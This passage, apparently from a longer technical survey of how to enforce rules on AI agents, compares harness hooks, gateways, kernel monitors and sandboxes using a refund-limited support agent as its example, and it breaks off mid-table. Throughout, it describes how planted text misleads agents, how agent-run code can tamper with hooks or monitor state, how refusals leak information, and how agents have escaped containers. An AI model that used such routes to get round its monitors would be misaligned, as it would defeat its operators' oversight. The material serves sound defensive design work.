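Many people who work on these controls recommend combining them. Toyoda and colleagues suggest pairing checks in the harness with monitoring in the kernel. CNCF calls its tool-call layer a complement to sandboxing and recommends kernel instrumentation for anyone who needs to know what programs do. Errico (2026), in *Vanta donates AARM to the Cloud Security Alliance*, calls layering "the recommended pattern" and says most production deployments end up with it, but gives no figures.

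Schneider and colleagues showed that monitors running in tandem enforce all of their policies at once, which supports combining checks. They define a policy as a condition on executions, the whole sequences of steps that a system takes. A monitor that works by stopping a system can enforce only safety properties, which require that some bad thing never happens. Any violation of such a property occurs within a finite number of steps, and no later step can undo it. With two monitors, the execution stops as soon as its next step would violate either policy. Stopping an execution can't violate a safety property, so the second monitor doesn't interfere with the first one's enforcement.

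```
executions permitted by A and B together  =  permitted(A) ∩ permitted(B)
routes covered by A and B together        =  covered(A) ∪ covered(B)
```

The first line is their result, and the second follows from guardscope's definition of coverage. Suppose the hook limits refunds to $100 per session and the gateway refuses any single refund above $50. The hook allows a first refund of $60, but the gateway refuses it, so no money moves. Neither program needs access to the other's rule.

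The result applies to monitors that stop executions, so it doesn't always apply to agent controls. AARM, for example, also allows a control to change a call's arguments. If the hook approves a message to a colleague and the gateway then changes the recipient to a mailing list, the hook hasn't checked the message that is sent. The final version of a call needs to pass every rule that applies to it, so the controls need to check the call again after any change.

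Combining checks adds protection but can also block more harmless actions. If a hook wrongly refused 2% of harmless calls and a gateway 3% of the same calls, the two together would refuse between 3% and 5%, depending on how much their mistakes overlapped.

Combining the monitors also doesn't help with an action that neither can observe. If a scheduled script sends mail without a tool call, the message goes out even though every event that the hook and the gateway receive complies with their rules.

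### What a second layer adds

Toyoda and colleagues conclude that combining designs outside the kernel adds information but no coverage. The five escaping routes support this conclusion, because none of the designs covers them and so no combination does either. The runs that combined Pi's permission rules with a gateway also support it. The gateway let the company inspect the contents and headers of HTTP requests as well, but the same eight actions went ahead unchecked.

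This goes too far as a general statement. Combining checks in the harness with a gateway and forced egress would stop direct network connections, which the harness alone does not. In the table, a plain gateway gets "depends" for tools that call a tool server themselves and for protocol requests other than tool calls, but the design that adds the same gateway to the harness gets "no" for both. Adding checks in the harness can't remove the gateway, so those two entries should presumably also read "depends".

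Combining the harness with the kernel gains much more. In the table, the harness covers the only route that the kernel can't. In the runs, checks in the harness caught the seven tool calls and ActPlane caught seven of the other eight actions, so together they would have checked 14 of the 15. Forced egress blocked the remaining action, the UDP send. Nobody ran this combination, and the 15 actions use only four routes, but the results suggest that the three controls can cover each other's gaps well, even where those gaps are large.

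Errico also recommends layering checks. For agents that a company hosts itself, he suggests checks in the harness first, a gateway for tools that use the protocol, and a kernel monitor behind them to catch forbidden operations. For agents that a vendor hosts, he suggests the vendor's hook, where there is one, and checks at the company's own tools. He argues that an attacker then has to get past several layers to break a rule undetected.

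That last claim is true only when several layers can apply the same rule to the same action. For the support agent with a shell, this happens less often than a diagram with three layers might suggest:

| Attempted action | Hook in the harness | Gateway with forced egress | Kernel monitor |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Refund of $50 through the refund tool, after $60 | Refuses | Refuses | Can't tell the amount |
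| Script contacts the payment provider directly | Receives only the command | Network setting refuses the connection | Can refuse the connection |
| Script deletes a local file | Receives only the command | Receives nothing | Can refuse the deletion |
| Scheduled script sends mail at night | Receives only the scheduling command | Network setting refuses, if it applies to scheduled jobs | Can refuse, if its rules follow scheduled jobs |

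Two layers can enforce the refund limit, and two can stop the direct connection. Only the kernel can reliably stop the deletion, so the other layers can't compensate if it lacks the right hook. Whether the checks cover the scheduled script depends on details of the company's setup that can't be determined from guardscope's runs or Errico's ratings.

Errico suggests using a single policy engine for all the layers, so that the same rules apply everywhere. This makes a rule harder to avoid, but it doesn't protect against a mistake in the rule. If somebody mistakenly enters the refund limit as $1,000, the hook and the gateway will both permit a $900 refund. Separate rules at each layer might catch such a mistake, but the company would then have to keep them consistent. Either way, it has to decide which layer receives enough information to apply each rule.

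## What each check understands and what it can tell the agent

Whether a layer can apply a rule depends on what the rule refers to. In the study behind ActPlane, Zheng and colleagues collected 84 instruction files, such as CLAUDE.md, from 64 popular software projects. Of the 2,116 statements in these files, about a third only describe the project. The other 1,361 are policies that require something, forbid it or attach a condition to it. The researchers sorted these policies by what a monitor would have to observe.

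| What a monitor has to observe | Share of policies | Example |
| :- | -: | :- |
| The agent's reasoning or wording | 17% | Explain the reasoning before a change |
| The contents of a file | 38% | Prefer one JavaScript keyword to another |
| One command, file access or connection | 29% | Never push to the main branch |
| Several events in order, or where data has gone | 16% | Run all tests before committing |

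ActPlane doesn't read file contents, so it can enforce only the last two groups, which make up 607 policies, or 45% of the total. A hook on the harness's file-writing tool is better suited to the second group because the tool call includes the new text. Zheng and colleagues recommend ordinary code checkers for that group.

Of the 1,127 policies outside the first group, 73.6% leave out details of the project or the current task that a monitor needs. For example, a ban on changing "upstream" code leaves out which directories hold that code, and a ban on unapproved updates leaves out whether the user has approved one. The share is 95% among policies that involve several events, so the policies that require a monitor to keep a record of earlier events are the least likely to name their commands and files. A language model sorted the policies and people checked a sample of 100 statements, so these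 percentages are approximate.

The agent can usually supply these details, but a monitor outside the harness has them only if its rules include them. In automated systems, a language model often translates the details into rules. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) warns that this translation is usually not validated, so a monitor may reliably enforce the wrong rule.

### Rules for customer-service agents

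The support agent's rules need less interpretation. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) examines the 126 requirements in three test suites, which cover a customer-service agent, an in-car voice assistant and a medical-records assistant. Ordinary code could enforce 93 of them (74%). Most of these 93 need only a check on the call itself, such as whether a ticket belongs to the customer who wants to cancel it. Only five require tracking earlier calls or the flow of data, and all five come from the medical policy, which a model wrote for the study. The other 33 requirements concern matters such as tone, invented facts, or whether a customer has "explicitly" asked for compensation.

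Even a few rules about history can cause many refusals. Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, checked the tool calls of customer-service agents against rules written in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. Their monitor stopped 1,702 calls. Of these, 411 came too early, mostly because the agent hadn't yet identified the customer or read the record. (The researchers had made two rules stricter than the original policy, and 164 of the 411 calls broke only those.)

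A gateway that keeps a session history could therefore enforce most of the support agent's rules that code can enforce. But checks on actions don't cover what the agent says to the customer. In Sankar and colleagues' tests, attacks that did their harm through the agent's reply succeeded in 30.2% of customer-service and travel episodes with the monitor and 41.0% without it.

### ActPlane's compliance experiment

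Zheng and colleagues also tested how well different checks get an agent to comply. They took 38 of the 607 enforceable policies, 20 about single events and 18 about several. For each policy a model wrote five traces, which are realistic stretches of programming work. Two of them comply with the rule, though they come close to the limit or resemble a violation. The other three break it in different ways:

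- In the direct trace, the agent makes the forbidden tool call.
- In the script trace, it writes a script containing the forbidden action and runs it later.
- In the hidden trace, the action sits in another file that the agent starts through a harmless-looking command.

The researchers replayed all 190 traces under five systems and let the agent take up to five more steps each time. A language model then judged each outcome, counting it as correct if the system left compliant work alone, or if it caught a violation and the agent turned toward compliance.

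| System | Correct outcomes | Violations handled correctly, of 114 | Compliant traces disturbed, of 76 |
| :- | -: | -: | -: |
| Prompt filter (a model judges each tool call) | 48.4% | 44 | 28 |
| Fixed patterns on tool calls | 45.3% | 38 | 28 |
| FIDES (labels on the data in tool calls) | 48.9% | 41 | 24 |
| ActPlane without explanations | 53.7% | 27 | 1 |
| ActPlane | 75.8% | 86 | 18 |

The systems did about equally well on direct violations. ActPlane's lead comes mainly from the script and hidden traces. The three tool-call checks caught almost nothing in the hidden traces because they received only the request to run an ordinary command, while ActPlane could check what the program then did.

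The size of the lead depends on the mix of traces. Two thirds of the violations were indirect because the researchers wanted to test that case, and the experiment doesn't show how often agents take indirect routes in ordinary work.

The same group built ActPlane and the benchmark, and the judge was the same model as the agent it judged. But the researchers reviewed 50 random judgments, as well as those the judge had flagged, and agreed with all of them. In a repeat with a second model, ActPlane scored 77.4% and the ranking was the same.

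The scores also reflect how well a model wrote the rules for each system. ActPlane missed 28 violations. After the researchers gave the rule-writing model the evidence and let it revise the rules once, ActPlane handled 26 of them. This shows that people can repair a faulty rule after noticing a violation, but not how well the revised rules would work on new cases.

In a separate test with 361 workplace and personal-assistant tasks, ActPlane prevented 78 of 106 unsafe outcomes. The ones it missed included harmful messages and changes inside a web service, where the kernel had no file or command to match. It also intervened in 16% of the tasks that had been safe without it.

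### What an explained refusal adds

The version of ActPlane without explanations used the same kernel engine but gave the agent only a generic error. Both versions detected about three quarters of the violations. According to the judge, the agent went on to comply after 97.7% of detected violations when it received explanations, and after 31.4% when it did not.

This comparison probably overstates the benefit. The judge is instructed to count a violation as handled if the agent has become aware of it and may try to comply, even if the agent never finishes the task. An agent that has just read which rule it broke meets much of that standard. *Can MCP Clients Decide What to Do After Failure?* (2026) makes a similar point about error messages that name the right next step. A model that takes the step has followed the message, but hasn't shown that it could have worked out the step alone. An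 operator may not care whether it could, as long as the message is right.

The messages also did some harm. ActPlane disturbed 18 compliant traces when it sent messages and one when it didn't. Zheng and colleagues attribute 17 of the 18 to rules that were too broad, but broad rules alone don't explain the difference. The likely reason is that the judge counts any warning about permitted work as an error, and without messages the agent often received no warning.

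Sankar and colleagues used a stricter measure and found a much smaller effect. They compared a bare refusal, which said only that the call hadn't run, with one that named the broken rule and gave a hint, such as to ask the customer to confirm. They counted a recovery when the agent met the missing requirement and then carried out the action, which happened for 5.5% of refused actions after bare refusals and 9.1% after explained ones. The rates are low partly because an agent shouldn't recover from some refusals, for instance when it has tried to change another customer's order. Overall task success rose from 68.9% to 70.9%, which could be chance. All five models came from one family, and the largest had 27 billion parameters. Larger models might make better use of the hints.

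Explanations did reduce repetition, cutting blocked calls from 983 to 719. Repeated attempts are also common in other studies. In one level of *APort Vault* (2026), a benchmark for payment agents, the policy refused every payment, and models made 9,385 attempts in 4,960 evaluations. *Permission Denied* (2026) reports an average of 10.5 blocked network operations per coding run that met a network restriction, though automatic retries by download programs may account for some of them.

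An agent can still complete a task after a monitor refuses a call. In tests from *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), agents completed 52 of 68 airline tasks and 108 of 131 retail tasks in which the monitor had refused a call.

An operator who installs a kernel monitor without the harness hook that passes on its messages gets something close to the 31.4% version.

### What a refusal gives away

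Refusals can also inform an attacker. In the main example of *Causality Laundering*, planted text makes an agent request /etc/shadow, the file where Linux keeps password hashes. The monitor refuses the request, and the agent then sends an email saying that the file exists. The email contains nothing from the file, so a check that follows data between successful calls would not stop it. An attacker could learn which files the company protects by making the agent request many of them in turn.

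How much information a refusal leaks depends on what the monitor looked up before refusing. If the agent gets "permission denied" for a file that exists and "not found" for one that doesn't, an attacker can learn which files exist. In the test, however, the proxy ARM refuses the request because the path matches a forbidden pattern, and it would give the same answer on a machine without the file. The refusal therefore shows only that a rule forbids the path. The claim that the file exists is a guess, though a safe one on Linux.

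ARM's rule against a call that follows a refusal would cancel much of the benefit of explaining refusals. If the support agent requested $50, learned that $40 was left and then requested $40, ARM would block the corrected request. *Causality Laundering* acknowledges that the rule can stop harmless calls and miss leaks that come later, but doesn't measure how often either happens.

Controlling what the message contains is easier. A reasonable approach is to include only what the agent could know from its own requests and results, plus rules the company would be willing to publish.

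| Reason for the refusal | What the agent can be told | What to leave out |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Refund exceeds the session limit | The limit and the amount left | Refunds made in other sessions |
| Order belongs to another customer | This customer has no such order | Whether the order exists, and whose it is |
| File is in a protected place | Which directories the agent may use | Whether the file exists, and why it is protected |
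| Message seems to contain a password | The message can't go out as written | Which pattern it matched |

The last row differs from the others because a pattern is easier to evade once an attacker knows it. A fixed limit or list of permitted values doesn't have this weakness. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) tested ScopeGate, which checks arguments against such lists and limits, with a model that tried to get past it and was told the reasons for each refusal. Over 40 rounds the model made 29 unauthorized requests, and ScopeGate refused them all. This was a short test with one attacker, but it supports explaining fixed limits and lists openly.

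*aiAuthZ* (2026) presents a gateway on a separate machine that sends the same explanation of a refusal to the caller and the operator's log, for example that the caller's role isn't on the permitted list. Separate texts would let the operator log the full reason while disclosing less to the caller.

Even a carefully worded refusal reveals that the call was refused, and an attacker can learn from a long series of refusals. A monitor could count refusals and hand the session to a person after several. It should keep this count separate from the ordinary usage limits. aiAuthZ doesn't count refused calls toward those limits, so that an attacker can't use up someone's allowance with bad requests.

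### Facts the mediator needs from elsewhere

A mediator outside the harness needs a source for the facts its rules depend on. According to *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026), a gateway's policy should use the agent's identity, the action, the resource, the complete arguments and trusted outside state. The model writes the arguments, so they show what it is requesting but can't establish that the request is authorized. Mellafe Zuvic warns against a design in which the model supplies both the action and the fact that authorizes it.

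A check can accidentally rely on information the agent supplies. To check who owns a ticket, the guardrails in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* add a customer number field to the cancellation tool, have the agent fill it in, and compare it with the number on the ticket. This catches the agent's mistakes, but a model that follows planted instructions could pass the check by entering the ticket owner's number. Sankar and colleagues' monitor avoids this problem by comparing the owner in the company's database with the logged-in customer.

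Approval is harder to establish because it often exists only in the conversation. In Sankar and colleagues' design, a trusted screen shows the customer the exact action, and the customer's confirmation authorizes only that action, once. In their experiments, a second model replaced the screen and judged from the dialogue whether the customer had agreed. Some of its records of consent were wrong, and the proofs about the rules couldn't detect those errors.

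Even an uncompromised harness can pass on the wrong context. When a conversation grows too long for the model's input, the harness has a model summarize the earlier part, a step called compaction. Fei, Fei and colleagues recorded 1,108 automatic compactions in Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex (*LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, 2026). Each time, the harness inserted the summary as a message from the user. A check that reads the latest user message to learn what the user wants may therefore be reading this model-written summary, which can include details an attacker planted.

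Fei and colleagues tested the consequences with Progent, which derives its rules from the user's request. They had it write new rules for each request, because the agent finished 68% of later tasks that way and only 12% with rules fixed at the start of a session. In one test, the user named an account for a payment, and a planted notice gave a different account as plain data. After compaction, the rules permitted a payment to the attacker's account in 91% of cases with one rule-writing model and 59% with another. When the models wrote the rules from the user's own words, the rules never permitted that payment.

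The remedy is to give the agent and the check different inputs. A trusted program adds a cryptographic tag to each user message on arrival. The agent still reads the summary, but the rule-writing model receives the complete, unaltered user messages. If a tag is wrong or a message is missing, it receives nothing. With this change, no attacker's action succeeded in 40 attacked runs. The support company's hook has the same advantage because it saves order numbers when the customer submits a message, before a summary can replace the customer's words.

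Signatures can also protect labels that record where data came from. *Agentic AI Defense* (2026) signs these labels so that an agent that passes the data on can't relabel it as trusted. The signature doesn't show that the original label was correct, and the mechanism works only if the layer records everything that influenced a call.

Supplying true information is also different from granting permission. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that is already allowed to write to Alice. A trusted directory may tell the agent which contact is Alice. If a document contains an instruction to copy in Bob, the agent needs a new permission, which the document has no authority to grant.

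For the support agent, the harness's reports deserve different degrees of trust even while the harness itself is intact:

| Fact | If the harness supplies it | Better source |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Session and sub-agent | Reliable, because the model doesn't write it | Customer-facing application or identity service |
| Customer's identity | Reliable unless the model fills it in | Signed token |
| Customer's words | Reliable until a summary replaces them | Customer-facing application, on arrival |
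| Customer's approval | Unreliable if a model infers it from the dialogue | Confirmation screen |
| Origin of an argument | Reliable only if the harness has tracked it from the start | Usually none |
| Reason for the call | Unreliable, because the model writes it | None |

None of these reports is reliable if other code can control the harness. In that case, the mediator can use them to refuse a call but not to allow one, as under the draft MCP extension. *AIRGuard* (2026) similarly lets the context of a single step narrow the authority granted for the task but never widen it.

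Suppose the gateway permits refunds only for the logged-in customer's own orders, up to $100 per session, and the harness reports that the customer wrote about order A-1093. The gateway can use this report to refuse a refund for order B-2210. If a malicious program changes the report to B-2210, this check no longer blocks the refund, but the ownership rule and the $100 limit still apply as long as the customer's identity and the session identifier come from outside the harness.

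## What protects the monitor from the agent it watches

Even a correct rule applied to reliable facts fails if the agent can change the monitor's code, policy or stored state, such as the refund total T. A gateway or kernel monitor gets some protection from the boundary between it and the agent. A monitor inside the agent's program has no such boundary by default, so the designers of inlined monitors had to build one.

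### How inlined monitors protected themselves

In *SASI Enforcement of Security Policies*, Erlingsson and Schneider (1999) say that the monitored program must not change the monitor's variables or bypass its checks. It also must not change its own code or run new code, since new code could undo the other protections. Their system, SASI, handled Intel x86 machine code and Java bytecode, the intermediate form that a Java virtual machine runs.

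For x86 code, the rewriter added a memory rule to whatever policy the operator supplied. Before an instruction that writes to memory, it inserted a check that amounts to this:

```
address = the place where the instruction will write
if address is outside the program's own data area:  stop the program
```

The monitor's variables lay outside that area, so the program couldn't overwrite them. Similar checks before branches, calls and returns let the program continue only at destinations the compiler had marked. The program therefore couldn't jump past a check to the instruction it guarded.

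Erlingsson and Schneider give an informal proof that this is enough. Suppose some instruction is the first to subvert the monitor. It must be a write, a branch, a call or a return, so a check comes directly before it. Nothing has altered or skipped that check, because this is the first subversion. The check must have run, and it would have stopped the program. There can therefore be no first subversion.

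The proof depends on the code having been compiled with gcc. Code from gcc doesn't modify itself, behaves the same after the rewriter adds instructions, and uses only the variables and branch destinations that gcc identified. Hand-written machine code may not meet these conditions. SASI also skipped checks on memory references through one register, because gcc keeps a valid stack address there. This saved time, but Erlingsson and Schneider call it "a questionable trade-off" because enforcement then relies on one more property of the compiler.

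Java bytecode needed less added protection because it is type-safe, which means a program can use each value only as its type allows. SASI gave the monitor's variables names and types that the program couldn't use. Type safety also rules out jumps to instructions without a label, and the inserted code had no labels. The virtual machine can verify type safety in the bytecode itself, so nobody has to trust the Java compiler. But the policy also had to ban reflection, which lets a program inspect and use its own parts at run time, and dynamic class loading, which brings in new code.

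A protected check may still fail to run before some relevant operations. Vanoverberghe and Piessens studied this problem for Microsoft's .NET in *A Caller-Side Inline Reference Monitor for an Object-Oriented Intermediate Language* (2008). In .NET, the text of a call may not determine which method will run, because the choice can depend on an object that exists only at run time or on a list of methods that the program can change. They prove that their rewriter catches every relevant call in a simplified model of .NET. The proof assumes that the policy code is in a trusted library, always finishes, and never calls back into the untrusted program.

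The rewriter has to be correct too. Schneider and colleagues warn that a bug in the optimiser, which removes unnecessary checks, could let a program violate the policy. They suggest that the rewriter also produce a certificate, a machine-checkable account of which checks it added and why it could omit others. A separate program then verifies it. This verifier can be very small, and they mention a proof checker that took about six pages of C code.

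### What a harness hook has instead

A hook's main protection is that the model produces only text, and the harness determines what happens to that text. The support agent's three tools can't write files, start programs or change the harness's settings, so nothing the model writes can alter the hook or lower T. The hook has no rewriter, memory checks or proof to protect it.

A shell changes this completely:

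| What the monitored party must not do | SASI, x86 code | SASI, Java bytecode | Hook, agent has no means to run code | Hook, agent runs code under the harness's account |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Change the monitor's variables | Checks before writes | Names and types the program can't use | No tool can reach them | Needs extra protection |
| Get round the check | Checks before jumps | No jumps into unlabelled code | The harness starts every tool | A program can act without a tool call |
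| Change its code or run new code | Checks on writes and jumps, and gcc's guarantees | Ban on class loading and reflection | No tool does this | Running new code is the purpose of the shell |

SASI could ban new code because the programs it protected didn't need any. A programming agent couldn't work under that ban because it has to write and run code. Normally, a program started by the agent runs under the harness's user account and can change whatever that account can change.

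The agent may be able to change the hook's configuration. According to Anthropic, Claude Code keeps user settings in the user's home directory and project settings in the project's directory. The harness can create the user settings file, so other programs running under the same account can usually write to it too. Even a tool that only edits files might be able to change the project settings if no rule protects them.

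The agent may also be able to reach the harness's memory and credentials. Operating systems have debugging interfaces that let one program read or change another's memory, and they often allow this between programs run by the same user. If the harness reads a key from a file, another program running under the same account can usually read that file too. A plugin or tool function that runs in the harness's process already shares its memory, so it doesn't need a debugging interface.

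### Which position holds against each threat

If the model is merely mistaken, nobody is trying to subvert the monitor, so a hook, a gateway and a kernel monitor all work, and the company can choose between them on other grounds. An agent with a shell could still do damage by accident, such as by deleting the file that stores T during a clean-up, or by changing a setting that keeps blocking its work because it mistakes the setting for a fault. Making the settings read-only and storing T elsewhere should prevent most such accidents.

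If none of the agent's tools runs code or writes files, a hook is about as safe as a gateway from tampering by an attacker who misleads the model with planted text. The attacker can only send requests to either one and read the answers. Either check could still apply a wrong rule or rely on a false fact, and moving the check wouldn't remove that risk. If the agent has a shell, the company has to plan for untrusted code as well.

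The positions differ most when untrusted code runs beside the harness. The company should assume that code running under the harness's account can change the hook. A kernel monitor keeps working as long as the code has only an ordinary user's rights. Code with administrator rights may be able to remove it, and Zheng and colleagues exclude both this case and a compromised kernel from ActPlane's guarantees. Even then, a gateway on another machine keeps its rules, its keys and T, although the code can still use the agent's token for calls that the rules permit.

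| What the attacker controls | Hook in the harness | Kernel monitor | Gateway on another machine |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Only the model's tool calls, none of which runs code or writes files | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Code in a separate account or sandbox | Holds if the isolation does | Holds | Holds |
| Code under the harness's account | May fail | Holds | Holds |
| Administrator rights on the agent's machine | Fails | May fail | Holds |
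| The gateway | Unaffected | Unaffected | Fails |

"Holds" means only that the attacker can't alter the monitor. Even a tamper-proof kernel monitor can't read the refund amount in an encrypted request. A hook that sends each call to a remote policy service belongs partly in two columns, because the service is remote but code that controls the harness can ignore its answer.

### Fixing the policy before the agent starts

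Operators can harden a hook considerably. The simplest measure is to fix the policy before the agent starts and keep the agent from writing to it, as ActPlane does for the operator's rules. Zheng and colleagues call this trust boundary "temporal" because a rule in place before the agent starts has full authority, whether a person or another agent wrote it. The operator should review the rules before starting the agent, because the kernel will enforce a faulty rule as strictly as a good one. For a hook, the operator has to protect the settings file, the script and every program the script calls.

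The refund total, T, is harder to protect because it has to change during the session. The company could store T in a small service that runs under a separate account and accepts only additions. A malicious program could then report false refunds and use up the allowance, but it couldn't lower T. If the program had the payment key, it could also issue a refund without reporting it. To prevent that, the service would have to keep the key and issue the refunds itself, which would make it a small gateway.

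### Settings that only an administrator can change

Claude Code and OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, both let an organisation impose settings on its users. In Claude Code, users can't disable the administrator's hooks, and managed settings override command-line values. For a few security settings, however, a stricter value from a lower level still counts, according to Anthropic's *Managed settings*. One option blocks other hooks, but Claude Code still loads those from the SDK and from plugins that the administrator has forced on, according to *Claude managed-settings.json · Codex requirements.toml*, a guide from the security vendor PromptArmor.

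According to OpenAI, if a user's Codex configuration conflicts with an administrator's requirement, Codex switches to a compatible value and notifies the user. Administrators can also list the permission profiles that users may choose. OpenAI's *Permissions* explains that Codex then denies every other profile, including any that a future version adds. This is a sensible default because a software update can't add a more permissive choice without the administrator's approval.

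Codex also limits what a project's own configuration file can set. OpenAI's *Configuration Reference* lists keys that Codex ignores in that file, including those for the model provider, notifications and telemetry. The file may come from a stranger or from the agent itself, so letting it decide where the harness sends its data would be risky.

These settings control the harness but not the scripts it starts. They also give power to whoever can change them, which for settings that come from Anthropic's servers means the organisation's owners. Anthropic's *Server-managed settings* advises restricting this access to trusted staff because a change applies to every user. An attacker with one owner's login might be able to weaken the hooks across the whole organisation.

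### A separate account or sandbox for tool code

The most direct protection against untrusted code is to give it fewer rights than the harness. The operator can run the tools' programs under another user account, or in a sandbox that limits their access to files and the network, while keeping the harness and its hook outside.

OpenAI does this with its own use of Codex. Its *Running Codex safely* says that the company's requirements permit only sandboxed modes, and that its network policy allows expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. The company's *Agent approvals & security* says that an administrator's network rules can't turn on access that the sandbox has turned off.

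The sandbox also has to protect files that other programs will rely on later. In Codex's default mode for version-controlled projects, code can write to the project's directory and to temporary directories. But OpenAI still protects some paths inside the project, including .git, the directory with Git's own data, because Git can run scripts from there, as in the *Kairos* example, and might later do so outside the sandbox. Hook scripts and project settings need the same protection, because the separate account achieves little if sandboxed code can write these files and the harness then uses them.

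### A protected monitor in the same process

A monitor that shares its memory with untrusted code can also be protected. *Making `syscall´ a Privilege not a Right* (Yang, Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues, 2024) presents nexpoline, which combines a processor feature called memory protection keys with a filter in the Linux kernel. The processor feature marks each page of memory with one of 16 keys, and a register determines which keys the running code may use to read or write.

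Nexpoline puts the monitor's data behind keys that stop the application from changing it. In the version that uses a Linux feature called Syscall User Dispatch, a system call works like this:

1. The application calls a short piece of gate code instead of the kernel.
2. The gate changes the register to open the monitor's memory, then checks the register's value. If the value is wrong, it ends the process.
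3. The gate sets a switch in protected memory that permits system calls.
4. The monitor checks the requested call and, if the policy allows it, makes the call.
5. The gate resets the switch, closes the monitor's memory and returns to the application.

If the application tries to make a system call without going through the gate, the switch is off, so the kernel diverts the call. Nexpoline also scans new code for instructions that change the register, since the application could otherwise use them to open the memory itself. These measures correspond closely to SASI's three obligations, but hardware enforces much of what SASI enforced with inserted checks.

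The simplest system call that Yang and colleagues measured took 215 processor cycles on its own, 457 with nexpoline, and 33,072 with ptrace, an older interface that passes each call to a monitor in another process. Nexpoline slowed the web server nginx by at most 5.3%, while a sandbox based partly on ptrace slowed it by 40% on average.

The guarantee assumes that the operating system is trustworthy, the monitor has no bugs, and nexpoline loads before the application. Nexpoline also has to disable debugging interfaces and make sure any program the application starts loads the monitor too. Some kernel features, such as io_uring, let a program submit work without an ordinary system call for each request, so the monitor has to control the setup of these features.

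This design would be most useful to a harness that runs plugins or tool functions in its own process. The hook could keep T and the payment key in protected memory. Speed is a weak reason to choose it for tool calls, since even 33,072 cycles take only about 12 microseconds at the test machine's 2.8 GHz. A hook in a separate process under another account is simpler and should protect T equally well.

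### What can go wrong with a mediator outside

Running the mediator in a separate process prevents the agent from writing to the mediator's memory, but the agent still supplies much of its input. A gateway has to interpret arguments that the model wrote and results that may contain an attacker's text. A bug in the code that interprets them could let a crafted message change a decision or take over the gateway. Adding functions such as inspecting results or translating between protocols increases the amount of code that must handle hostile input correctly.

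A compromised gateway can also do much more damage than a compromised hook, because it may expose the keys for every agent behind it instead of putting just one agent's tools at risk. The company can limit the damage by using several gateways and by replacing broad, permanent keys with short-lived ones that allow only the operations a tool needs.

A gateway without any such bug can still act on the wrong user's authority. If its payment key works for every customer's orders, the gateway can refund a stranger's order when it mixes up two sessions or uses a customer number that the model wrote. The payment provider will accept the request because the key is valid. Security engineers use the term "confused deputy" for a program that others can trick into misusing its authority. Giving each user a separate token reduces the risk, because the token limits a mistaken request to that user's account.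 It doesn't help if the gateway selects the wrong token.

A kernel monitor has a different weakness because it depends on the kernel and on whoever may load programs into it. Schneider and colleagues already considered the kernels of their time "unmanageably large and complicated", and a flaw anywhere in that code might let a program get past the monitor. The program that loads the monitor also needs extensive rights, so an attacker who gains control of it can change the policy for every process on the machine. The monitor can't run on a safer computer either, because, as Toyoda and colleagues note, it has to run on the same system as the agent.

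In *Airlock*, Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues (2026) try to avoid trusting the agent's kernel. They argue that containers and ordinary virtual machines are no longer sufficient, since agents have escaped from both. Airlock runs the agent in one confidential virtual machine and its supervisor in another. The processor and its firmware protect each machine's memory from the other machine and from the host's operating system. The agent's machine cannot use a network or storage device on its own, so its file and network operations have to go through the supervisor, which applies the policy and keeps the keys.

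Code that takes over the agent's kernel still can't change the supervisor's rules or read its keys. If the agent finds another way onto the network, it won't have those keys. The guarantees cover access to files and networks, but Abdollahi and colleagues exclude misuse of services that the policy permits. For example, if the support agent may contact the payment provider, Airlock's network policy won't by itself enforce the $100 limit.

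The supervisor remains a single point of failure. If an attacker takes it over, the company can no longer enforce its rules, protect its keys or trust any later logs. To protect the earlier record, Airlock can send evidence of its log entries to an external append-only ledger. Investigators can then detect later alterations, but they can recover only as much of a deleted entry as the ledger contains.

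### What the company has to trust

A system's trusted computing base is the set of parts that must work correctly for the policy to hold. Schneider and colleagues want it to be small and simple, just as Anderson wanted the reference monitor to be. SASI did well by that measure, since its policy compiler and rewriter for x86 code came to about 5,000 lines, although enforcement also relied on gcc.

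A hook's own script may be shorter still, but it depends on the whole harness, including its libraries and plugins. A bug in the dispatcher could skip the hook or ignore its result. The company also relies on the operating system to keep tool code away from the hook and the dispatcher.

The lists of trusted parts vary widely among newer systems. *Faramesh* (2026) describes an external service that converts each request to a standard form before checking it. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that runs commands in a disposable copy of the file system and keeps the changes only if the policy allows them.

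| System | What its designers list as trusted | What enforcement also depends on |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Faramesh | Code that standardises requests, decision engine, log | Tools that obey the decisions |
| ActPlane | Enforcement engine in the kernel, operator's policy | The rest of the kernel, compiler for the operator's rules |
| Tether | Kernel, system-call tracing, file-system layer, network proxy, code that infers actions, Lean's proof checker, compiler and runtime | Correct labels on sensitive files |
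| Airlock | Hardware, firmware and everything in the supervisor's virtual machine | Operator's choice of policy |

A system that lists few trusted components can still depend on others. *Faramesh* leaves the tools out of its trusted base but assumes they follow its decisions, so a tool that ran despite a refusal would break the policy. Zheng and colleagues leave ActPlane's compiler out of the trusted base and say bugs in it can weaken only the agent's own rules. This seems optimistic, since the operator's rules pass through a compiler too, and a mistake there could change what the kernel enforces.

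Classifiers raise a similar problem. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) keeps language models and other classifiers outside its trusted base but lets some policies use their verdicts. For those policies, its guarantee covers only how the system carries out a verdict, so a classifier that wrongly labels a message harmless can still let it through. The company therefore has to trust the classifier, even though the design places it outside the trusted base.

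How much of the system must be trusted depends on the rule as well as on where the monitor runs. A gateway can enforce the $100 limit without trusting the harness, but if a rule relies on the harness's copy of the customer's message, the harness must be trusted too.

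## Rules that depend on history, and calls that run in parallel

Both of the support agent's rules depend on what the agent has already done. To apply them, a monitor needs a complete, correctly ordered record of earlier calls that the agent can't alter. The order is easy to keep while the harness carries out one call at a time. But a model can issue several calls in one turn, and several sub-agents can work at once, so two checks may read the record at the same moment.

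### Two refunds at once

Suppose a customer complains about two orders, T is 0, and the model requests two refunds of $60 in the same turn. The limit is still $100 per session. The harness starts a check for each refund:

| Step | Check for the first refund | Check for the second refund | Stored T |
| -: | :- | :- | -: |
| 1 | Reads T = 0 | | 0 |
| 2 | | Reads T = 0 | 0 |
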